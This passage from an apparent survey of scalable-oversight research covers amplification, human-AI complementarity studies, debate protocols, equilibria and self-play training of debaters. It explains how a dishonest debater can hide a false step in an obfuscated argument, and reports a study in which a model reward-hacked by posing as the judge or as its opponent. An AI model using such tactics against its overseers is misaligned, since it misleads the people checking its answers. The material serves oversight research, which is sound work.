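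Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With trees two levels deep, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought had picked the passing mark after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so widely that the choice made a big difference. With one other reasonable-looking setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

One of the false claims was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation did, so the second expert had no good reply. The judges who accepted this step were wrong, even though they used the evidence sensibly.

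### How errors accumulate

If a calculation has 63 steps, each right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the result is right only 53% of the time. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* concludes that developers have to amplify reliability along with capability, and suggests letting people go back and correct earlier answers. It also warns that a large tree can fail without any visible mistake, because each person does something sensible with the part they see and nobody sees the whole.

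Christiano and colleagues measured this effect in the card puzzle. The system was always less accurate than the combination of system and algorithm it was learning to copy. At each depth, that combination was slightly less accurate than the system alone was one level down, because it needed several correct replies to get one answer right. The losses in accuracy were small here, partly because the system could keep practising the easier questions until it was nearly perfect.

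The effect of small errors depends on how the person combines the replies. Suppose the system can be off by up to 0.1 each time it copies an answer. The tram estimates will end up within 0.2 of the fixed point, because each one passes on only half of the other's error. But if the person adds two replies at every level, as in the sums, the maximum error doubles at each level and then grows by another 0.1 from copying. After six levels, the answer could be off by up to 6.3.

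If the mistakes were independent, trying every step three times and taking a majority vote would raise the accuracy of the 63-step calculation to about 98%. But three copies of the same system tend to make the same mistake, and so would three copies of Hugh.

### Recent tests of the human's step

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 project on summarising whole books as an early success for training by decomposition on a realistic task. The 2026 study examined how well people answer questions with help from decomposition, without training a system on the results. It also reversed the roles, so that GPT-5-mini split each question, answered the parts and rated its confidence in each answer. People filled in the parts where its confidence was low, and the model put the final answer together.

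The researchers tried this on 191 questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on questions about facts. It didn't rise on three tests of whether someone was lying or hiding something. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model broke down the topics of the conversations instead of the question of whether anyone in them was being deceptive. The gains are rough, since each kind of question had only about 15 to 30 cases, but the failure fits Ought's experience with the film reviews, in that a reader may need the whole text to tell that something is off.

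For tasks that are hard to split into parts, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing supervision among experts in different fields. An expert who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one in her own field, and developers can train models on these partial judgments.

A larger study, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a similar method with one of Google's Gemini models on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. With the model's help, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that the model got wrong by itself, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. (The researchers didn't set this up as a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.)

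Shi and colleagues also found that people's mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than two different models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). This makes people useful for catching errors that a vote among AI systems would miss, but only if they think for themselves. On one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in most sessions people only had its answers left to review. The closer a person comes to approving whatever the system suggests, the closer amplification comes to the case where every set of answers is a fixed point, including the one the system started with.

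## Arguments too costly to refute, and protocols that answer them

In the debate about the primes below 16, Bob won because he knew at every step which half of Alice's count was wrong. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters often end up in this position. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can easily find the false one, even though both know the conclusion is false. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

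### A factor that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. Nobody is known to have found the two primes, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She splits the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into a lower and an upper range, and says that neither contains a factor. Exactly one of them does, and Bob knows this because he has run the test. But if he could reliably say which one, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

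Bob can only guess which range is right, with an even chance at each split. After 30 splits, his chance of still being in the right range is about one in a billion, and he needs roughly a thousand splits to reach a single number. The judge then divides RSA-2048 by that number, finds a remainder, and rules for Alice.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, but their proof requires Bob to always pick a half that contains an error. With unlimited computing power, he could do this by factoring the number. When the debaters have limited power, the game still has an honest equilibrium, but they can't play it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that in that case the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems whose written solutions can be checked in polynomial time by a computer that can use random coin tosses. Debate would then solve few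 problems that a single system couldn't solve by writing out its whole argument.

Bob can't win by saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose the roles are reversed, and an honest debater gives a long proof that the quick test works. Her opponent says he doesn't know which step is wrong but is sure one is. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it probably has no flaw, and another who says it probably does, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

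In this example, Bob could respond that a proof about the test is much easier to check than the absence of factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano accept this and use RSA-2048 only as a simple illustration. They were more worried about dishonest arguments that look the same as honest ones.

### How to hide a false step

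They describe how to build such arguments. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true, and argues in two steps: "A", and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's steps is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

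She then defends each step in the same way, using a new claim B for "A" and a new claim C for "if A, then F". This gives four steps, only one of which is false.

| What is the case | The only false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false and B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| A is true and C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| A is true and C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

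If Bob doesn't know whether A, B and C are true, he has a one-in-four chance of finding the false step. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, so his chance is one in 1,024.

Debaters can do much the same when they argue about physics in ordinary language. They choose a subclaim that would support their answer if the judge assumed it. The subclaim is probably true if their answer is right, and has an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. By repeating this, they either reach something true or collect enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question in their experiments, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string.

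Honest arguments about the same questions were long too. Two honest argument trees had about 30 steps each when less than half filled in. The biggest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws in the dishonest arguments. One reader suggested that Bob should debate whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that Bob may not be able to explain his suspicion to the judge. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to say why.

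Amplification has the same weakness. If the person splits a question into parts that the system can't answer, the resulting tree of subquestions may produce a wrong answer and look just like a good tree until somebody expands all of it.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. This is true when the argument is short, or when it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later researchers have built protocols on each condition.

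### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, rely on arguments short enough to write out. They call their protocol doubly efficient because it limits the work of the honest debater as well as the judge's:

1. Alice, Bob and the judge share a set of instructions for answering the question. Some steps call for human judgment.
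2. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
3. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge checks only that step.

The instructions fix the steps, so Alice can't choose a split that makes Bob's task hard. Bob finds a mistake by following the instructions himself. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only slightly more time than carrying out the instructions once. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the work is. In another version, Alice also supplies the argument, but she must write all of it down. For RSA-2048, she would have to write a line for every possible factor, so she could never finish.

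The researchers also consider a judge whose answers vary, since people don't always give the same verdict on the same question. In their example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, developers ask raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

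Small misstatements can add up, though. Suppose the final answer depends on 1,000 judgments that must all come out "yes", and Alice gives each a probability of 100% when the true figure is 99.9%. She would report that the final answer is certain, when its probability is only 37%. The guarantee therefore requires instructions that limit this effect by some factor K, so that changing the probability of each judgment by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than K points. The number of verdicts the judge must give grows with K². When every judgment matters, K can be as large as the number of steps, and debate then saves the judge no work.

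The published protocol takes about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step, even when K is 1. So the theorem shows that the number of samples need not grow with the length of the work, but it doesn't show that the number is small.

Having to write everything out is also a severe restriction. An AI system may quickly reach an answer by reasoning that people could follow only in a version far too long to write. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments accurately on any step.

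### How much the judge has to read

The amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length because a debater can point her to one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that she must read to be guaranteed the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

They also prove that the judge can't decide correctly by reading much less. If she reads 19 bits and each one determines where she looks next, she can reach at most 524,287 different positions across all possible values of those bits. When the question is a million bits long and any one of them could change the answer, she will never look at some bits that matter, so she needs to read at least 20. Choosing some positions at random would save her at most three bits.

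Showing that some problem needs many more bits would be hard. Proving that a problem in NP needs even six bits more than the logarithm of the question's length would also prove that any circuit solving it needs at least eight logic gates per bit of the question. The best such bound proved for any specific problem is about five gates per bit.

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the case of limited debaters open. In the debate about RSA-2048, the judge could easily read which number Bob points to, but Bob doesn't know where to point.

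### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He says how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and she has to find a mistake in his probabilities. (They first posted the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects its main theorem.) A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim under debate is true.
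2. Alice says whether his probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice gains points if his new probabilities imply that she was right about the old one, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

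Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. To score, Alice needs a subclaim where he is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she hides another flaw in the same way in the next round, he will be wrong by about one point. Because she can't find the flaw either, she earns almost nothing.

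The protocol has a proven guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims and splits the claim in a stable way, she can expect a positive score whatever Bob does. The points at stake grow every round, so when Bob's false probabilities contradict each other or the judge, she gains more than she has lost. If Alice is dishonest, then for any strategy she uses, Bob has one that keeps her average score close to what her correct answers earn.

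This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows very fast with the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, one part of the bound is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers, so the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find him.

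A split is stable if small chances of error in the subclaims can cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

Suppose two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority finds. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong. If each favourable study has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 40% chance of being wrong, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4. The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is false given the others), and its proof failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

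An honest Alice needs stability because Bob could otherwise split a large lie into many small ones. Suppose a true claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He then gives the claim a probability of zero but gives each subclaim 90%, which is only ten points too low, so Alice can't gain much from any of them. His probabilities are the same as those of the honest Bob who faced a hidden flaw. The two debates are therefore indistinguishable under the protocol, and Alice loses both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the safe side, because instability can make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one win.

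### Catching a lie by sampling

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues present a simpler protocol, which Chen, Li and Xun designed with Brown-Cohen. It works for the same kind of stable splits:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims, and answers "yes" or "no" to each. When combined by a rule that everybody has agreed on, these answers must give her original answer.
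2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to split that one next.
4. After a fixed number of splits, the judge answers the last subclaim herself. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose a statistical method counts as justified if most of 99 papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If there is in fact no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding one that doesn't.

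Alice's claim that 50 of the 99 papers support the method is wrong if even one of those 50 doesn't support it. Bob's random pick would then catch her only one time in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. With a limit of 4, she loses as soon as she makes this claim.

The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, comes from research on how many inputs a computer must read to calculate a result. To find it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. If reversing Alice's answers to every subclaim in a group would change the result, the weights in that group must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight Bob can assign across all the subclaims while meeting this condition.

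For the 66 papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, because no group of fewer than 17 can change the majority. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each one can change the majority by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting all her wrong subanswers would change the result, so those subanswers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

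Suppose Alice has to split three times, with 99 subclaims each time and a limit of 4. If her first answer is wrong, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a wrong subanswer at the first split, and the same chance at each later split if his previous pick was wrong. The judge therefore catches her with a probability of at least 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4). Each run needs one verdict from the judge, while the full tree has 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 final subclaims. If developers run the debate 64 times, they will catch a lie at least 63% of the time, and with 300 runs at least 99%.

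Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by questioning the judge. Take a true claim with a sensitivity of at least 4 at each of three splits, and suppose a checker can see the whole tree and ask the judge *m* questions. Some group of final subclaims has at most an *m*/64 chance of being checked, and reversing the judge's answers to that group would make the claim false. If *m* is small, the checker would nearly always see the same answers whether or not that group was reversed, so he would give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one. To be right at least 90% of the time in both, he needs at least 52 questions. In general, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ raised to the number of splits.

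The proof assumes that no two final subclaims require asking the judge the same question, and that she is an oracle whose workings nobody can see. Whether real people judge like a fixed oracle is a separate matter. A protocol might do better if it used Bob's ability to solve the problem, which this one ignores. It might also do better if the debaters could read the "code" of human judgment, as some classical proof systems require for computer programs, but Li and colleagues think this is implausible.

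With these rules, a simple program could do Bob's work, so developers may not need a second debater at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single AI system proves its answer to a checker, who verifies a small sample of the human judgments that the answer depends on. This works if changing a small fraction of those judgments would not change the answer. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that if an answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker may have to verify all of them.

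According to Li and colleagues, for a single split this condition is a special case of theirs, but the two methods cover different situations. The single system's whole calculation must be fixed at the start, while Alice can choose how to split each subclaim when she reaches it.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best when the other, the follower, gives the best reply to it. Alice leads because the proof can construct a good strategy for Bob only after hers is fixed. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice's honest strategy is dominant, because she can win with it no matter what Bob does.

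| Solution concept | What it requires | Protocol | Where honesty holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither player gains by changing strategy alone | The original debate game | On every question, if the right answer can always win |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The leader does best, given that the follower will reply as well as possible | Prover-estimator debate | On average, with exceptions on a small share of questions |
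| Dominant strategy | The strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does | Doubly-efficient debate; the protocol of Li and colleagues | On every question that meets the protocol's conditions |

The average guarantee has demanding conditions. Suppose there are three splits, ρ is 4, and developers want Alice to answer more than 95% of questions correctly. The theorem then requires that her splits are stable, and that she knows the answers to her subclaims, on all but about 4 in 100,000 questions. Developers wouldn't know which questions, up to 5% of them, she gets wrong. If hard safety questions were rare in training, for example, she could get them all wrong without lowering the average much.

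Picking a paper at random is dominant for Bob only in a qualified sense, because he would win more often if he happened to know which paper was unsound. Random picking is close to the best he can do only when developers repeat the debate often enough to catch nearly every lie. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies than with a Stackelberg equilibrium, because neither side has to keep adapting to the other.

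### Claims that turn on one step

Stability excludes claims that a single false step among many would overturn. If a claim needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, its sensitivity is 99, and after three such splits Bob's search would be proportional to the whole tree of 970,299 subclaims. Claims with only a few conditions are still manageable. For example, the claim that someone can travel to Bali has a sensitivity of 3 if it requires a valid passport, a flight and enough money.

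The halving trick behind the PSPACE theorem is also unstable in this sense. A calculation is correct only if both of its halves are, so the sensitivity is 2 at every split. A calculation with a million steps needs 20 splits, and 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is more than a million, so Bob would need about as many runs as there are steps. Mathematical proofs and claims that a program has no bugs have the same problem.

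Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the exclusion for questions that depend on human judgment, on the grounds that people should distrust an argument that needs many rough judgments to fit together exactly. Peirce gave similar advice in 1868, when he wrote that philosophers should reason as if making a cable from many thin fibres, not a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. But some true claims depend on every part being right. For example, a contract with 1,000 clauses has no costly mistakes only if every clause is right, and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate mentions a misplaced comma that cost the United States government $38.4 million.

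Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against one careless judge, but it doesn't make the contract less fragile. If three people judge each clause, two false verdicts out of 3,000 are enough for a lie about one clause to succeed.

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove the exact parts of an argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For software, Alice could support her claim with so many tests that a few unreliable ones wouldn't matter, though passing them would show only that the code probably works. Doubly-efficient debate can handle a fragile argument that is short enough to write out, provided people's verdicts on its steps don't vary. These methods don't cover long, fragile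 arguments that depend on human judgment. If Alice knows that the 1,000 clauses are all correct but can defend the contract only clause by clause, she loses at the first split under a sensitivity limit of 4, just as she would if one clause were wrong.

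## Whether training reaches the honest equilibrium

Proofs about a debate protocol describe what happens when both sides play well, but developers start with a model that argues badly, reward it after each debate, and hope that it moves towards the equilibrium. Training may never get there, just as rock-paper-scissors players can go in circles by countering each other's last move. In a game with several equilibria, training may also settle in a dishonest one.

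### A game with more than one equilibrium

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposed a game that rewards each statement separately instead of one winner at the end. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge assesses only the newest statement, assuming nobody will rebut it. If she thinks it decisively rebuts the previous statement, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gains nothing. The debate may stop at random after any turn.

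In Demski's example, someone has found $100 and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. Bob concedes. Each has rebutted the other once, so both finish on −1, and Bob would have done better to concede at the start.

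Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, can be rebutted, because it is hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could explain its flaw to the judge. If the assumption holds, the game has an honest equilibrium. Suppose Alice tells the truth and rebuts every lie, and the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn. If Bob answers a true statement with a convincing lie, he gains 1 point and then has a 90% chance of losing 2, so he loses 0.8 points on average. He loses nothing by conceding. If the penalty were only 1 point, he would gain 0.1 on average and would lie in the hope of having the last word. Demski therefore made the penalty larger than the reward, which makes the game non-zero-sum.

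The assumption that bad arguments have rebuttals doesn't rule out rebuttals to good ones, and even a true statement may have a rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. Suppose Alice notices that Bob has lied. She gains 1 point by exposing the lie, but then loses 2 if Bob replies with another convincing lie. If she expects this to happen more than half the time, she should concede. Either honesty or lying can therefore sustain itself, because debaters who expect honesty will expose lies, which deters lying, while debaters who expect lies will concede at once, which lets lying succeed.

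Developers would find it hard to tell the two apart, because debaters in the honest equilibrium also concede at once. They have no reason to object to an honest answer. Training would then produce few examples of the later turns, in which debaters are supposed to learn to expose lies.

Rohin Shah, who had distinguished the strong and weak versions of factored cognition in the comments, took this further. If every statement, true or false, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones, so no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. If the dishonest debater runs out of convincing lies before the debate ends, an honest debater gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium even in the ordinary zero-sum game.

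Demski conceded that he had no good argument for his scoring rule, and agreed that nothing favours the honest equilibrium if the debaters are clever enough. He still hoped that dishonest rebuttals, even if they always exist, might be harder to find than honest ones. If so, training might find honest play first. This is a claim about learning, so analysing the game's equilibria can't establish it.

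### Play without regret

Game theorists know one reliable way to reach an equilibrium through repeated play. It relies on regret, which is how much more a player would have won by sticking to the single best move throughout, given what the opponent did. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has won 30 of 100 rounds and lost 40, and her opponent has played rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. If she had always played paper, she would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a total of +30 instead of −10. Her regret is therefore 40, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret method brings the average regret per round down towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

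If both players of a zero-sum game use such methods, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium:

1. Suppose Alice has won *u* points per round on average, and each player's regret is at most 0.01 per round.
2. Since Alice has little regret, no single move would have won her more than *u* + 0.01 per round against the mix of moves that Bob used.
3. Since Bob has little regret, no single move of his would have held her below *u* − 0.01 per round against the mix that she used.
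4. Now let each of them pick moves at random from their own past mix. Alice will win between *u* − 0.01 and *u* + 0.01 per round, and neither player can gain more than 0.02 by switching to something else. The two mixes are almost in equilibrium.

This guarantee covers the average of all the rounds, not the latest one. Two players can circle an equilibrium forever while their averages approach it. To use the guarantee, developers would have to keep old versions of the debaters and choose among them at random for each question. The guarantee doesn't apply if they deploy only the final version, as they normally would.

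Debate also has far too many possible moves for the standard methods, which keep a score for each one. A statement of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of scores with an idealised search tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. Earlier work had shown that no fast method can guarantee low regret with this tool alone, but it becomes possible if the tool adds random noise to the scores before choosing. The total regret then grows with the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the logarithm of the number of possible statements. For statements of 1,000 bits and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret falls to 0.05 after roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor.

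Their own algorithm also limits a player's internal regret, which is what she would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time she made it. In each round, it computes a fixed point, a mix of moves that the most promising replacements would leave unchanged. Limiting internal regret matters in games that are not zero-sum, like Demski's, where low ordinary regret guarantees less. If both players have low internal regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium: if someone drew a pair of moves from the record of play and told each player only her own, neither would want to change it. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so if the game has a dishonest Nash equilibrium, players with low internal regret may still end up there.

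Chen and colleagues found that adding noise in small debate experiments improved the outcome in some settings. Real language models only approximate the search tool, since no model can find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements.

### Learning the judge's standards

Lechner and colleagues object that this approach fixes the payoffs in advance and assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct. In their model, the debaters must learn how the judge decides. In each round, a question arrives, Alice gives an answer and argues for it, Bob argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be following, but not which one she follows. They see her verdicts but never learn the right answers.

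In the simplest example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the right answer is "yes". Alice can use argument A, which is sound, or argument B, which is not. If she uses A, the judge answers "yes" whatever Bob says. If she uses B, the judge repeats Bob's answer. Alice starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it while she wins, and switches to a random untried combination when she loses.

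| Alice's answer and argument | Bob always repeats her answer | Bob always says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because of A | Verdict yes, Alice wins | Verdict yes, Alice wins |
| Yes, because of B | Verdict yes, Alice wins | Verdict no, Alice loses |
| No, because of A | Verdict yes, Alice loses | Verdict yes, Alice loses |
| No, because of B | Verdict no, Alice wins | Verdict yes, Alice loses |

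A Bob who agrees with everything seems useless, but he meets the standard that earlier theory set for a good debater, which is to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice has the right answer and the sound argument from the start, and Bob loses every round whatever he does. By this standard, all of his strategies are equally good. But with the agreeable Bob, Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with "no, because of B", and she will then win every round and be wrong forever. On average, at least a quarter of all her answers are wrong. (The exact share approaches a third in a long run, because she can also end up there after losing with "no, because of A".)

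Lechner and colleagues propose judging Bob by his regret instead, counting only the rounds he lost but could have won. The Bob who always says the opposite has no regret. Against him, Alice loses with every combination except the right one. She is equally likely to try zero, one, two or three wrong combinations first, so on average she loses 1.5 rounds and makes at most 1.5 mistakes, however long the run lasts.

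This is an instance of a general bound. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. If Bob can't beat Alice's argument, her answer must be right, so Bob could have won every round she got wrong. If he wins such a round, it adds one to Alice's regret, because she could have won with the right answer and a sound argument. If he loses, it adds one to his own.

In practice, developers reward Bob for beating the Alice he actually meets, not for doing well in the worst case. If he ever tried contradicting her when she said "no, because of B", he would win and learn to do it again. The failure in this example is therefore a risk mainly for debaters who don't try enough different things.

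### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Even debaters who aim for low regret can do worse as opponents than as partners. In another example by Lechner and colleagues, the debaters don't know the answer to one question, but the judge always rules correctly on it. They also face an endless supply of other questions, and everybody knows the answer to each is "no". Each of these has two arguments, one of them sound, and nothing about one question helps with the next. If Alice picks the unsound argument, Bob can get the judge to say "yes".

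Alice can only guess which argument is sound. A Bob who takes every opportunity will beat her in half of these rounds, although her answers are right. No strategy can guarantee her a better result, but a much worse one gives the same guarantee. If she tossed a coin whenever the special question came up, even after the judge had ruled on it, she would still lose no more than half of all rounds on average. If only the special question came up, half of her answers would be wrong. Two cooperating debaters who wanted to give right answers would make at most one mistake, the first time they met the special question.

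A sensible Alice could also stop making mistakes after the first one, even while playing against Bob. The example shows that a worst-case standard can be too weak to rule out foolish play, which is a smaller problem than opposition preventing debaters from learning.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But developers who don't know the right answers can't directly reward debaters for giving them, so they would have to reward something they can observe, such as agreement. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) warns that agents who revise their answers towards agreement suppress informative disagreements. Competitive training doesn't guarantee correct answers either, because each debater gains by convincing the judge whether or not its answer is correct.

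Wrong verdicts make learning much harder, even for cooperating debaters. Suppose the judge always follows her rule, and let *d* be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters who don't choose at random can be sure of not exceeding. If she departs from her rule in *k* rounds, there are cases in which every strategy makes on the order of *kd* mistakes. A strategy based on majority votes makes at most 16*kd* on average. With *d* = 20, 100 wrong verdicts could therefore cause something like 2,000 wrong answers. Suppose instead that the debaters were told the right answer after each round, and that 100 of those reports were false. They could then check themselves against the reported answers, which debaters who see only verdicts can't do, and keep their mistakes much closer to 100.

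### Debaters trained by self-play

An early attempt to train language models as debaters, by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic in 2023, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters argued about questions on short stories, and another language model judged the debates without seeing the story. According to Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, the debaters can show the judge verified quotations, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

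The debaters practised against copies of themselves, using a variant of a method that pushes a model towards the better of two outputs. As they got better at winning, the judge's verdicts became more accurate. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not improve accuracy. But the researchers assigned the sides, so each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The experiment could therefore test whether better debaters make the truth easier for a judge to see, but not whether debaters learn to defend the true answer when they can choose a side.

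In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer, Shah and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. As Alice, the model solved a problem and chose its own answer. As Bob, it criticised the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge did not change during training.

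The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one model against the judge without Bob and another directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it is less certain than reported because the researchers counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

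The more important difference appeared later in training, when Alice's reward without Bob kept rising while her accuracy fell (reward hacking). By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training then.

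Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters had stopped learning. A steady win rate doesn't prove this, because it also occurs when both players improve at the same speed. So they matched versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run. Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob stopped improving at about 25%. They saw no clear cycles after that, but they could have missed a slow one because they compared only versions no more than 5% of the run apart.

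### Where the debaters settled

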